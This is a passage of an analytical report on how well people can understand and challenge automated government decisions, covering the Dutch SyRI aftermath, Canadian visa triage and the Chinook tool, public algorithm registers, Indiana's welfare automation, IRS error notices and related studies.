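No single system replaced SyRI, but similar projects continued after the ruling in dozens of low-income neighbourhoods, according to documents obtained by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch programme Argos. In Overvecht, a district of Utrecht, the city worked with the tax, benefits and employment authorities. In such projects, they analysed data that included water and electricity use, bank accounts and family relationships. Lighthouse Reports' *The Algorithm Addiction* describes how some projects also used the algorithm from the childcare affair to flag suspicious addresses. The court had struck down the provisions on SyRI but left in place agencies' general power to exchange data to combat fraud.

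The minister responded by ordering an external review, and the government later announced that it would halt all neighbourhood projects aimed at benefit fraud, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Automating Distrust*. Journalists' work and freedom of information requests led to these changes, which the judgment had not brought about.

A new Dutch law on data sharing took effect on 1 March 2025. The Government of the Netherlands' *Entry into effect of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act* (2024) says that the law covers four existing partnerships, which deal with organised crime, money laundering and complex care and safety problems. The law is therefore not a direct successor to SyRI, although critics have called it the Big Brother law. Computable, a Dutch trade publication, reports that people get a notification when the partners exchange their data. The SyRI legislation did not require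 this. A notification could let someone ask further questions, but knowing that data was exchanged does not tell them what the partners concluded from it.

In May 2026 the State Commission against Discrimination and Racism, an advisory body set up partly because of the childcare affair, urged the government to stop the data-driven profiling it still uses. The commission said that citizens often do not know that the government is profiling them or what criteria it uses (quoted in NL Times, *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt*, 2026). The Government of the Netherlands (2026) told parliament that it would respond in its reply to the commission's final report.

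Amsterdam gave reporters a model meant to detect welfare fraud, along with extensive documentation, but data protection law barred the city from sharing the scores of real welfare recipients. Even with the model, the reporters needed the city's help to see how it had treated people. They sent their tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned the totals. The city shelved the project in autumn 2024, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*.

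### Cases from the United States and South Africa

American claimants have got further in finding out how a system works. Stewart's *Beyond Explanation* (2026) lists three such cases among 168 disputes over algorithms. *K.W. v. Armstrong*, about Medicaid in Idaho, led to disclosure. *Ledgerwood*, about Arkansas's ARChoices benefits programme, led to a change in the system. *Bauserman*, about MiDAS, the Michigan unemployment agency's fraud system, produced $20 million. A separate case against MiDAS's suppliers was still pending when Stewart recorded it.

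Stewart classifies all three as cases with full access to evidence, meaning that the claimants obtained the system's inputs, its outputs, and either its logic or enough comparable cases to argue that a different input would have changed the result. A decision letter seldom contains any of these. Of the remedies, disclosure would help anyone who later faces the same formula, a changed system would help future claimants even if they never hear of the case, and money would mainly help those whom the agency has already harmed.

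A court can also uphold a system that the person affected cannot check. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin defendant objected to the use of a risk score called COMPAS in his sentencing. He could not verify the score or compare his treatment with other defendants', and he lost. The Dutch claimants knew no more about SyRI, but they won, probably because Article 8 required the government to justify its intrusion, so the information it withheld counted against it. Loomis, by contrast, needed the missing information to make his own case.

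In South Africa, the problem lay partly in rules that applicants could see. On 23 January 2025 the High Court ruled that parts of the regulations for the Social Relief of Distress grant, a small monthly payment to people with little or no income, were unconstitutional. Applicants had to apply online, and the social security agency checked their bank accounts for money coming in. A deposit may be a loan or a relative's one-off gift, so an applicant could understand why the agency had refused her and still have a good reason to object. The government sought leave to appeal, so the ruling may not be final.

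### What 168 cases can show

Stewart assembled the cases to find out whether people who obtain evidence about an algorithm do better than people who don't. The cases date from 2012 to 2025 and come from legal databases, regulators' records, journalism and academic surveys. Thirty concern government benefits, and the rest concern subjects such as hiring, credit, policing and social media. Stewart counts a case as a success if it ended in a judgment for the claimant, a court order, a regulator's finding, a settlement of at least $50,000 or, according to the appendix, a change of policy.

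| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Ongoing | Success rate among resolved cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 | 97% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 | 9% |

Among resolved cases, claimants succeeded in 101 of the 109 where they had some access to evidence and in 1 of the 11 where they had none. All six cases that failed despite full access were American cases against online platforms, which a federal statute shields from much liability for what their users post.

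The quality of the organisation's explanation made almost no difference to whether claimants succeeded. Claimants with evidence succeeded about as often after a detailed explanation as after none (94 per cent in both groups). Four claimants had a detailed explanation but no evidence, and all four lost. This fits the experience of CK, the Austrian phone customer, who knew her score and some of the factors behind it but couldn't check how Dun & Bradstreet had calculated it. However, these are only four cases, from a group that is itself tiny.

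The size of that group is uncertain, because the appendix lists 14 resolved cases without access, rather than 11. Three of them (against Redfin, Macy's and LinkedIn) appear in the main discussion as cases where claimants had evidence and still lost, which would explain the difference. In three others, all brought by drivers against Uber or Lyft, the appendix attributes the outcome to an arbitration clause. Such a clause keeps a dispute out of court, so it could explain both why the drivers did not get the evidence and why they lost. The one success, over California's mass lockout of unemployment claimants in 2021, came from public outcry and pressure from legislators.

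Stewart coded all the cases alone, then recoded 50 of them after two weeks and reached the same answer on access to evidence in 47. This shows consistency, but it can't rule out a mistake made both times, and SyRI looks like one. Stewart records it as a success with full access, although according to the judgment the government withheld the model, the indicators and the data, and the court refused to order disclosure. Moving SyRI to the group without access would change that group's success rate from 1 in 11 to 2 in 12. The gap between the groups would remain very large, but the best-known European victory over a welfare algorithm would be an exception to the pattern.

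Stewart says the gap almost certainly reflects selection and doesn't show that evidence causes success. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, so many people without evidence never appear in the data. Claimants who obtain the evidence and find nothing wrong may drop the case, which leaves the stronger ones. A judge may also be more willing to order disclosure when a claim already looks good. Government agencies had access in all 34 of their resolved cases, probably in part because many of them can demand documents, and they also have lawyers and money. The comparison is also uncertain because 17 of the 28 cases without access were unresolved.

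Claimants won something in 102 of 120 resolved cases, but it is very unlikely that 85 per cent of everyone who disputes an automated or assisted decision would do so. People rarely sue over a correct payment or a refusal they accept, and a system that works well and explains its decisions leads to few lawsuits. A collection of court cases will therefore contain far more failures than a random sample of government systems would, and it can't show how common such failures are. There is also no baseline for comparison, because nobody has assembled a matching set of disputes over decisions that officials made unaided.

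Individual cases are more informative than the totals. A judgment can establish what a government refused to tell a court, as in SyRI, and disclosure can reveal a formula that no claimant had seen. But a case can only begin if someone knows enough to sue. Organisations brought the SyRI case, and the court held the claims of the two private individuals who had joined them inadmissible. Many of the residents with risk reports in Rotterdam or Haarlem, who had the most reason to complain, probably never knew the reports existed.

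## What governments publish and what applicants make of it

Dutch residents could in principle have learned about a SyRI project from the Government Gazette. Several governments now publish much more about their software, in public online registers and impact assessments. Canada's immigration department is among the more forthcoming, and researchers have compared its documents about one system with what visa applicants write to each other.

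### How Canada sorts visitor visas

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) has used software to sort visitor-visa applications from China and India since 2018. In January 2022 it added a model for every other country, according to IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the minister. *Differential Outcomes in IRCC Decisions* (Bellissimo, 2022), an immigration lawyer's brief to a parliamentary committee, describes how applications are processed. The software first applies rules written by experienced officers, which pick out complex applications and send them directly to an officer. A model then sorts the rest into low, medium and high complexity. For low-complexity applications, the software approves the applicant's eligibility, and an officer checks only for problems such as a criminal record before making the final decision. For all other applications, an officer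 also assesses eligibility.

The software cannot refuse anyone or recommend a refusal. At worst, it leaves an applicant in the slower queue. According to IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022), eligibility assessments of the simplest applications became 87 per cent faster. IRCC checks that the model still works by having officers fully review some of the applications it selected for approval.

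Officers at Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) don't see the model's rules or its analysis. But an officer who has to assess an applicant's eligibility can guess that the software didn't approve the application, since approved applications normally arrive with that part done. IRCC trains officers not to treat the lack of an automatic approval as a reason to refuse.

The Iranian man whose visa IRCC refused in November 2024 applied when the third model was already in use. If he applied from abroad, software would have sorted his application. It presumably didn't approve his eligibility, because the officer later doubted that he would leave Canada. The judgment in his case doesn't mention any of this, though he could have worked it out from IRCC's website.

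He could not have found the rules, because IRCC keeps them internal to prevent fraud. According to its *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*, some of them come from machine learning, which looks for patterns in past applications to estimate how likely an officer is to approve a similar one. They have an if-then form that reviewers can read, and IRCC contrasts them with "black-box" technology. In Burrell's terms, the obstacle for applicants is therefore secrecy rather than complexity.

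Bellissimo objected that rules learned from officers' past decisions could repeat those officers' biases, and that outsiders couldn't check for this without seeing the rules and the data. He had some reason to worry, since employees in focus groups that IRCC had commissioned reported that colleagues called certain African countries "the dirty 30".

### The impact assessment and the peer review

IRCC published its algorithmic impact assessment of the system in January 2022, more than three years after it began using the first models. Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Not Enough?*, analysed the assessment and a peer review by the National Research Council, a government research body.

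The assessment has 65 questions about risk and 41 about what the department is doing to reduce it. Only nine of the 65 require a long answer. The total score put the system at the second of four levels, which the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* defines as moderate impact. IRCC rated the effect on people's rights and freedoms even lower, at little to none, partly because the software approves applications but never refuses them. IRCC stated that the algorithm was not difficult to interpret, but gave little detail about which features the model uses, how it separates simple from complex applications, or how the sorting affects applicants. The department also listed procedures for testing bias and for logging cases in which officers override the software, but repeatedly noted that many of these materials were not public.

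The peer review is more technical. The reviewers identified the model as a decision tree, which sorts applications through a series of simple tests, and praised its transparency. They endorsed retraining it every three months. They also suggested experimenting with more complicated models, including neural networks, but IRCC kept decision trees because they were easier to explain. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022), the web page that carries both documents, includes a warning that the review dates from 2018 and does not cover everything in Canada's later Directive on Automated Decision-Making. The review also predates the model that now sorts applications from most of the world.

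IRCC's choice of a simple model helps anyone who can inspect it, such as an auditor or the department's own lawyers. A visitor who read both documents would learn that software sorts applications like hers and that it could not have refused her, but not how it had classified her application or why. The most practical hint is in the 2022 briefing, where IRCC's example of a simple application is one from certain people whom Canada has approved to visit in the past ten years.

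### What applicants ask one another

In September 2025 Das and colleagues collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums about Canadian immigration. A language model converted each post into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and a clustering program grouped similar posts into 42 topics. Three topics were specifically about visitor visas: refusals, delays, and when and how to apply. The researchers read and hand-coded the roughly 160 posts in these three topics, about 5 per cent of the collection.

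The researchers found that reviewers inside government could examine the model and called it transparent, while applicants without that access tried to work out the criteria from each other's refusals. One person posted about a friend who needed a transit visa for a layover of about four hours. The friend had declared 1,500 Canadian dollars for the stop, but Canada's immigration department (IRCC) refused him, saying his finances were insufficient for the purpose of his travel. "Is this not enough?" the person asked. In discussions like this, other users suggest providing proof of property ownership or a letter from an employer approving the leave.

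Applicants also believed that their exposure to the system depended on their country. An Afghan living in Kuwait wondered whether to apply with his wife and children or alone, and how large a bank balance to show. Another user asked whether an American visa would speed up the process. The assessment describes one procedure for everybody and mentions bias testing by gender but includes little about nationality or wealth.

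The third gap was about waiting. One woman's parents and brother had been refused visas for a summer visit. After discovering she was pregnant, she reapplied for her parents but worried that a second refusal would hurt their later chances. Users compared IRCC's published processing times with their own, and one reported an answer after 270 days when the official figure was about 400. IRCC had classed the system's effects as moderate and reversible, which takes little account of a missed birth or an expired job offer.

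The forum posts are good evidence that IRCC's documents don't answer applicants' questions, but weaker evidence about the software. An officer decided that the transit passenger had too little money, and applicants could have been just as puzzled before 2018. The oldest post dates from June 2021, so there is no earlier period to compare. The belief about countries has some basis, since China and India have their own models, but the posts can't show whether nationality changes how a model treats anyone. The researchers argue that faster processing mostly benefits people whose applications were already straightforward. That seems right, but IRCC says sorting frees officers to work on harder cases, and the forums don't provide the processing data needed to tell whether those cases now take more or less time than they otherwise would.

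People who receive a visa quickly have little reason to post about it, and the collection excludes anything that users or moderators had deleted. The researchers do not treat the posts as representative. They also did not ask whether anyone had read the impact assessment, though its contents suggest that reading it would not have helped the man with the layover.

### Chinook and the generic refusal

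Applicants and their lawyers have mostly complained about a different tool, Chinook, which IRCC also introduced in 2018. It is built on Microsoft Excel and displays information from the department's case system in columns, so that an officer can look at many applications on one screen. It also supplies ready-made reasons for refusal, which the officer can adapt. Meurrens on Immigration, a lawyer's website, quotes the program's opening message, which warns officers that it does not replace reading the documents.

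IRCC has said for years that Chinook does not use AI and does not make or recommend decisions. But Chinook may affect refused applicants more directly than the triage model does. The model influences how closely an officer examines an application, while Chinook can supply the wording the officer uses to explain a refusal.

The Logic's *Internal IRCC tool to speed processing of immigration applications raises concerns* describes Abigail Ocran, who wanted to leave Ghana to study business in Calgary. IRCC told her that her uncle in Canada, who was paying for her studies, was too remote a connection, and that her family ties to Canada made it doubtful she would go home. The government did not disclose that it had used the Chinook tool on her application until after she had gone to court.

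In October 2024 the Federal Court considered Chinook at length. Fatemah Mehrara, an Iranian woman, had run a production business until the pandemic and wanted to study management in Canada so that she could start another. The officer could not see how the course fitted her career. Mehrara's lawyers argued that Chinook had affected the decision and that the court could not review it properly, because IRCC deletes daily all the material the tool generates, including officers' working notes. The officer testified that she did not know what the tool's "risk indicators" were. These are warnings about patterns IRCC associates with fraud and other problems, and Mehrara's file had none.

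Mehrara won because the officer's reasons did not address her detailed study plan. The judge found no sufficient connection between Chinook and the mistake, and held that the deleted material was not relevant to this case. He added that daily deletion "may not reflect best practice" and that the material might matter in other cases, particularly those with risk indicators.

*Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026) discusses this case and four others. Applicants won if they could show that the officer's reasons didn't fit their evidence, whatever part Chinook had played, but lost if they objected to the tool in general. Anyone who blames the software must connect it to a specific error, which is hard if the department has already deleted the working notes. IRCC also refuses to release the keywords and indicators that officers enter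 into the tool, on the grounds that publishing them could encourage fraud (*Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making*, IRCC, 2024).

IRCC has documented Chinook, which helps officers write refusals, much less fully than the software that can only help applicants. *Uses of technology across the department* lists nine tools that approve all or part of an application automatically, and eight have a completed impact assessment. The exception is the software that makes the final decision to approve some travellers for an electronic travel authorisation, which IRCC developed before the government required assessments. For a tool that puts application information into one spreadsheet, evidently Chinook, the assessment is still "in progress".

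Some of IRCC's statements in the 2026 briefing are also hard to reconcile. IRCC says it does not allow generative AI to support decisions on applications, but it lists "generative AI for creating summaries" among the technologies it uses, without explaining what the summaries are for.

The officers' notes that IRCC now sends with most refusals are probably more useful to applicants than any of these documents, because the notes concern their own cases. The notes may still be incomplete. The Government of Canada advises people who go to court to state that they have not received the reasons, even if they have a note, so that the court can ask for the full version.

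### Registers and inventories elsewhere

British departments must publish a record for each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions or interacts with the public. There were six such records in spring 2024. A year later there were 59, according to the UK government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). *Designing transparency for government AI*, a 2026 article on the OECD's AI policy website, gives a total of 125, and *Algorithmic transparency corpus*, compiled by the private training firm Tesseract Academy, has 136 from 73 public bodies. Asked in February 2026 whether the government kept a register of its AI systems, a minister pointed to these records, as Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026) shows.

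By the end of 2025, UK government departments had published a record for every relevant tool they had identified by March that year. The target excluded the public bodies attached to departments, many of which deal with citizens directly. Departments also identified their own tools, so the total doesn't show how many they missed. The government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* lets them withhold information that might harm law enforcement or commercial interests, or help people game a process. These exemptions easily cover fraud detection, where a wrongly suspected person most needs the information.

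A claimant who found the right record could learn that a department uses a tool on claims like hers, but not whether the tool had flagged her own. The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* reports a March 2026 evaluation of how far the records increase public understanding and trust. It gives no results, and it describes the method as an analysis of the published records. Such an analysis could show whether departments write clearly, but finding out what readers understood would require asking them.

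The American federal inventory is about 30 times as long as the British one. Caputo cites a version updated in April 2026 that lists 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of which agencies classed as high-impact. The difference in length doesn't show how much more Washington discloses than London, because the American list covers uses of AI in general, while the British one covers only tools that influence decisions or deal with the public. The American inventory is limited to federal agencies, so it leaves out state systems such as those that claimants challenged in Idaho and Michigan. Because it lists only AI, it may also omit fixed-rule programs like Colorado's. Its entries describe uses rather than cases, so a person could at most learn that an agency uses AI for her type of application.

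Australia has no comparable list, so its information regulator, the OAIC, checked what agencies put on their websites. Its *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act* covers 23 agencies that have legal authority to automate decisions, under 64 statutes. In October 2025 reviewers searched each site as a member of the public might, to find out whether the agency used automation. Four agencies disclosed that they did but were unclear about how. Nine mentioned automation without confirming that they used it, and ten did not mention it. None had published a policy on it.

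Those figures may overstate the problem, because an agency with authority to automate might not be using it, and the reviewers did not ask. They instead searched news reports and other outside sources, and found only two more agencies that were probably using automation without disclosing it. That made six likely users, four of which had disclosed their use. The other 17 may be using automation without disclosing it or not using it at all, and a claimant can't tell which. The regulator also did not name the agencies, so she can't look up the one that handles her claim.

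The Netherlands opened a national algorithm register in December 2022, after the childcare benefits affair. It now has hundreds of entries, which authorities write about their own systems. More than three years after the register opened, the State Commission against Discrimination and Racism reported that citizens were unaware of government profiling. Its finding does not show whether profiling systems are missing from the register or are listed there but few people look.

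### Reading on other people's behalf

A good argument for registers is that journalists, auditors and lawyers will read them and can act for people who don't, including the benefit claimants whom hardly anyone expects to browse them. This partly answers Ananny and Crawford's objection to disclosure, because a parliamentary committee or a court has some power to act on what it learns.

Official documents have sometimes been useful in this way. Bellissimo used IRCC's own overview of the triage system to explain it to members of parliament, and recommended that the law require transparent decision trees and outside audits with enforcement powers. In Mehrara's case, the immigration lawyer William Tao submitted a 1,105-page affidavit, nearly all of it documents about Chinook and related tools. The government tried to have it struck out, but the Federal Court ignored only the legal argument. It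 admitted the rest and used it to describe how another program searches applications for patterns linked to past fraud.

Cases in which a register entry led someone to challenge a decision are much harder to find. Ocran and Mehrara both went to court because their refusals made no sense to them, and the software became an issue in the course of their cases. Dutch reporters learned about the neighbourhood projects that followed SyRI from documents they had obtained themselves. Entries may have helped people in less visible ways, such as by showing a lawyer which documents to request, but an authority would not learn this by counting its published records.

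In Australia, a rule that an agency failed to publish might be more useful to a claimant's lawyer than a published one. OAIC explains that, under the Freedom of Information Act, an agency must not disadvantage a person by applying a rule it failed to publish if she could lawfully have avoided the disadvantage by knowing about it. OAIC now treats the use of automation as information that agencies have to publish. A claimant who learned of such a rule some other way could therefore try to rely on the agency's failure to publish it.

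## Automated and human-run offices compared

Registers and impact assessments describe what automated offices disclose today, but not how well people understood the decisions of human officials. Without that baseline, a comparison applies the double standard that Zerilli and colleagues criticized, which demands more transparency from automated systems than from people.

### How clear human-run offices are

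Processes that staff run on paper can be very hard to follow. In 2025 an American court ruled in *Kwong v. United States* that the pandemic may have postponed tax deadlines until July 2023, which would make many earlier penalties and interest charges improper. The Taxpayer Advocate Service (2026), a watchdog inside the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), estimates that the IRS imposed such charges on tens of millions of people. The government has appealed. To protect a claim in the meantime, people generally had to send in a paper form, which staff process by hand. They had no reliable way to track the form online and might never hear whether it had arrived.

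Refused refunds are a similar case. In the 2025 fiscal year, the IRS sent about 637,000 letters refusing refund claims in full or in part. A taxpayer has two years from the letter to sue. Asking the IRS to reconsider doesn't extend that deadline, even though an internal appeal took 337 days on average. The taxpayer can request an extension, but the letter doesn't clearly explain how, and the Taxpayer Advocate Service says some IRS employees may not know the option exists.

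Appeal results suggest that officials' decisions are also often wrong, or at least are overturned when new evidence is heard. In Britain, officials decide claims for Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, with the help of a health assessor's report. In recent years, tribunals have changed roughly two-thirds of the decisions that reached a hearing, according to official statistics. In the United States, judges have allowed around half of the previously refused Social Security disability claims they hear. These figures cover only people who took their appeals to a hearing, so they don't give the error rate for all refusals, and they don't show whether applicants understood their refusal letters.

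### Why few appeals can mean two things

Authorities like to cite low appeal rates, as Australia's Department of Human Services did after its Robodebt pilot. Suppose three offices each refuse 1,000 people. The first wrongly refuses 100 of them but explains its decisions well, and 80 of the 100 appeal. The second also makes 100 mistakes, but its letters are so obscure that only eight people realise they have a case and appeal. The third makes ten mistakes and explains its decisions as well as the first, so eight people appeal there too.

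The first office has an appeal rate of 8 per cent and looks the worst. The second and third both have a rate of 0.8 per cent, although one has confused its claimants and the other has mostly treated them correctly. If every appeal succeeds, the success rate is 100 per cent in all three offices and doesn't distinguish them either. Real claimants also stay silent because they are ill, afraid or short of time, which makes the numbers even harder to interpret.

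An authority could tell the second office from the third by rechecking a random sample of refusals that nobody had appealed. Reviews after the fact can do something similar. PBS's *How algorithms to root out welfare fraud often punish the poor* reports that Michigan's review of its MiDAS system found 93 per cent of the fraud findings were wrong, but a comparison would also need the error rate from before automation.

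### Indiana's county-by-county experiment

Indiana came closer to providing both halves of the comparison, though by accident. In 2006 its governor, Mitch Daniels, complained of errors, fraud and very poor service in the state's welfare offices. Each local caseworker had a set of families, met them in person and guided them through their applications. Officials worried that these relationships invited fraud, and in one case a caseworker had colluded with members of a church congregation to take $62,000. The state's error rates for food aid were slightly above the national average but below those of neighbouring Ohio and Michigan.

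Indiana gave IBM a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract to process applications online and by telephone. About 1,500 of the welfare agency's 2,200 employees moved to IBM's call centres. A computer put tasks in a queue, and applicants spoke to a different person each time they rang. The state still made the final decision on who was eligible, so these were assisted decisions. The new system mostly automated the help that caseworkers used to give.

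IBM's system reached 12 Indiana counties in October 2007, 27 more in March 2008 and another 20 that May. The state then stopped the expansion because the system was performing badly, which left 33 of its 92 counties with their old offices. Wu and Meyer (2023), in *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, used this split and records of nearly three million recipients to estimate how the change affected enrolment.

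Their method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the unautomated counties from the change in the automated ones. In a hypothetical case where enrolment rose by 10 per cent in the unautomated counties and fell by 5 per cent in the automated ones, the estimated effect would be a fall of about 15 percentage points. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that hit both groups equally, which matters because the Great Recession was pushing people onto benefits at the time. The method works only if enrolment would have changed by the same amount in both groups without automation. The automated counties were poorer and more rural, but food-aid enrolment in the two groups had followed nearly parallel paths for 18 years. Wu and Meyer left out the state's two most populous counties because they were too unlike the rest for a fair comparison.

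| Programme | Estimated change in enrolment after one year | How often recipients had to prove eligibility again |
|---|---|---|
| Cash assistance (TANF) | −24% | Every 6 months, plus reports of any change in income |
| Food aid (SNAP) | −15% | Every 6 to 12 months |
| Health insurance (Medicaid) | −4% | Usually every 12 months |

New enrolments fell by similar proportions in all three programmes. The programmes differed because people already on benefits dropped out fastest where they had to deal with the office most often. Those who dropped out tended to be needier than other recipients, with lower incomes, less education and more disability. Among new applicants, the less needy stayed away. Indiana cancelled the contract in December 2009 and brought back face-to-face help, but four years after the system ended, Medicaid enrolment was still 2 per cent lower in the counties that had used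 it.

Part of this loss was probably a loss of understanding. People received notices that the state had refused their application or was about to end their benefits, but the notices never identified the mistake. Staff often treated an error on a form as a refusal to cooperate. Someone who had left out a payslip couldn't tell that sending it would solve the problem, and no longer had a caseworker to ask.

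Enrolment is still only a proxy for understanding, because people also lost benefits for reasons they understood. One woman with terminal cancer missed an interview because she was in hospital. She rang the call centre to explain, and the state cut off her benefits anyway. By early 2009 the system had lost nearly 283,000 documents, and even a clear letter would not have helped people whose papers had disappeared. Conversely, a recipient may keep her benefits for years without knowing how the office calculates them.

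Wu and Meyer also couldn't isolate the effect of the software, because Indiana brought in a contractor, ended face-to-face help, made people resubmit old paper records and became less forgiving of mistakes, all at once. They estimated the effect of the whole package, but an office could automate its paperwork and keep its caseworkers. As their title indicates, they studied what happens when automation goes wrong, which is a narrower question than what automation does. Texas had a similar failure. It cancelled a contract for computerised eligibility decisions in 2007 after the system wrongly ended thousands of cases in a two-county trial.

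### The tax office's error notices

Tax is a better example of ordinary automation because the software has worked at enormous scale without collapsing. When the IRS finds what it considers an arithmetic or clerical mistake on a tax return, the law lets it change the return and charge the extra tax at once, without first sending the formal notice otherwise required. The IRS typically sends several million "math error" notices about such changes each year, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *A Win for Taxpayers* (2025). Moneywise, a personal finance site, reports a lower IRS count of just over one million for the 2024 fiscal year.

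A taxpayer who disagrees has 60 days to ask the IRS to reverse the change. If she misses the deadline, she generally can't go to the Tax Court and has to pay the disputed amount, then sue to get it back. A taxpayer who can't understand the notice may therefore lose the chance to challenge the change before paying.

Many notices did little to help with this. Some stated only that "your income or deductions were calculated incorrectly". Others listed several possible errors, and the recipient had to guess which one applied. In 2021 more than five million notices about a pandemic tax credit left out the 60-day period. The law already required each notice to state the alleged error and explain it, but the IRS had interpreted that requirement loosely.

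The notices were confusing because of their wording, not because the decisions were too complex to explain. A program that changed the credit on line 30 of a return must have applied some rule to that line, and the notice could have named both the line and the rule. Elizabeth Warren, one of the senators behind the reform, made much the same point when she said that the IRS already knew the answer. An official filling in the same template by hand would have confused people just as much.

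The U.S. Congress' *Public Law 119–39* (2025), signed on 25 November, now sets much of that wording. A notice must describe the error in plain language and give its type, the line of the return where it occurs and the relevant section of the tax code. It must also itemise every resulting change to the taxpayer's figures. The deadline for objecting must appear in bold 14-point type next to the taxpayer's address on the first page. A list of possible errors no longer counts as an explanation. If the IRS later reverses the change, it must explain the reversal too.

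For the pandemic credit, the Taxpayer Advocate Service suggests a notice explaining that the IRS changed line 30 because its records show the person had already received the full amount. The taxpayer could check that against her bank statements. The IRS probably could not find enough clerks to write millions of such explanations by hand. The itemised figures may be less helpful, since they can range from taxable income to credits carried forward, and a reader could miss the one change that matters.

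The new rules apply to notices sent after 25 November 2026, so it is too early to judge their effect. In June 2026 the Taxpayer Advocate Service warned that the protections would work only if the IRS updated its systems and handled objections on time. It wants the IRS to publish response rates, repeat contacts and the number of errors it corrects. Comparing those figures before and after the change would show whether clearer letters help people object. It would not show the effect of automation, because software made the corrections in both periods.

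Congress also ordered a trial, due by May 2027, in which the IRS will send some notices by certified or registered mail and report whether more people respond. If many more do, some of the people who didn't respond to earlier notices never saw them, so their silence had nothing to do with whether they understood or accepted them.

The law doesn't cover a second kind of automated letter, which the IRS sends when a return doesn't match what an employer or bank has reported. In that letter, the IRS proposes a change and gives the taxpayer a chance to reply before she owes anything. She is in a better position than the Child Benefit claimants in Britain, whose payments stopped before they could answer, but she still depends on the letter to learn which two figures don't match.

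### When automation makes things clearer

Taxpayers can also see the data that employers and banks report about them before any dispute arises. The Swedish and Danish tax agencies send most people a return already filled in with their reported wages and interest. Recipients check the figures and correct them if necessary. Taxpayers who start with a blank form may learn what the agency has on file only when it accuses them of a mistake.

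Pre-filled tax returns help people understand the data more than the rules. Someone can recognise her salary and still not know why she owes that much tax on it. She may also approve a wrong figure because it looks official, or overlook a deduction the agency didn't know about. Robodebt's portal also showed people a tax-office figure, but didn't make clear that the program would average it. A pre-filled form helps if it shows people the figures that the decision will use, while they are still easy to correct.

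Automatic payment goes further and removes the need to apply. The Taxpayer Advocate Service has proposed this for the pandemic-era tax charges. The IRS would identify the affected accounts and adjust them itself, instead of waiting for people to learn about a court ruling and post a form. Of those who had paid such charges in the previous two years, about 84 per cent had incomes below $100,000, and many had probably never heard of the ruling. They would get their money without understanding anything about it. That seems acceptable when the payment is correct, but a person the program missed might not find out that she had been eligible.

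### Checking Californian explanations against the law

Counties that run CalFresh, California's food-aid programme, use a mixture of fixed rules, automated screening and caseworkers, and must send people a notice explaining each decision. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, built a program to test whether such an explanation is consistent with the regulations.

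A language model translates each regulation and the county's explanation into logical statements, such as "if gross income exceeds the limit for this household size, the applicant is not eligible". A separate program called a solver then checks whether these statements, the facts of the case and the outcome can all be true at once. If they can't, it identifies the regulations that conflict.

The researchers took 50 cases from published appeal decisions and reconstructed the explanations from those texts. The solver accepted nearly all of these explanations, including all those about income, residency, citizenship and resources, and nine out of ten about student status. To test whether it would catch a bad explanation, the researchers kept the wording but reversed the outcome, so that, for example, a county approved someone because she earned too much. The solver rejected nearly all of the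 altered explanations, but it was less precise in identifying the relevant regulations, particularly for income.

The researchers created the contradictions in the experiment themselves, so the results don't show that Californian notices often break the rules. The abstract could give that impression, because it says that the method reveals violations in explanations that look reasonable. If anything, the original notices suggest that counties usually give reasons that fit the law, but they are a small and unusual sample, since every case had gone to a hearing.

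One of the cases shows that a legally valid explanation may do little for the recipient. In June 2020 San Diego County told a man who lived alone that his food aid would stop because his gross income was above the maximum for a one-person household. He earned $728.11 a month at a shop and received $1,950.30 in unemployment benefits, a total of $2,678.41. The limit was $1,354, or $2,082 under a more generous test. His income exceeded both, so the solver accepted the explanation.

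The man didn't dispute either amount. He testified that someone had told him his unemployment benefits wouldn't count. The reason quoted from the notice was correct but didn't address what he had been told. At a telephone hearing in September, he learned how the county had reached its total. A list of the income the county had counted would have immediately shown him where he and the county disagreed, and a program could have printed it as easily as a caseworker could have written it.

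Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla designed their checker to work on any explanation, whether from an official or a program. Researchers could run it on letters an office sent before and after automating, and ask recipients to explain why they were refused and what they could do about it. None of the research on Indiana, the IRS notices or CalFresh measured people's understanding both before and after automation, so it can't show whether understanding got better or worse.

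## Experiments and surveys on explanations

To find out whether someone has understood a refusal letter, a researcher has to ask her a question with a right answer, such as what would have to change for the authority to say yes. The researcher can also ask whether she knew that a program had made the decision, whether she trusts the authority, whether the decision seemed fair, or whether she feels any control over decisions like this. She could answer the questions about trust, fairness and control sincerely without having understood the letter.

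Most experiments and surveys on automated government measure attitudes, and only a few test understanding. But experiments have an advantage over the Indiana comparison, where the state changed its software, staff and paperwork at once. An experimenter can show randomly chosen groups the same decision with different explanations, so any difference in their answers beyond chance comes from the explanation.

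### Whether people know that software is used

In late 2024, 18 per cent of people in the United Kingdom had heard of AI that assesses eligibility for welfare benefits such as Universal Credit, and 24 per cent had heard of AI that predicts whether someone will repay a loan. By comparison, 93 per cent had heard of driverless cars. The figures come from the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), a survey of 3,513 people run with the Alan Turing Institute. Awareness of the benefit and loan systems had barely changed in two years.

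The survey is better than most in this field because the researchers drew their sample from a panel that recruits people at random, and 62 per cent of those they invited took part, including 222 who answered by telephone. But people can have heard of a system without knowing much about it. The researchers did not ask whether AI had ever assessed respondents' own claims or loan applications, because they thought people would probably find it difficult to say.

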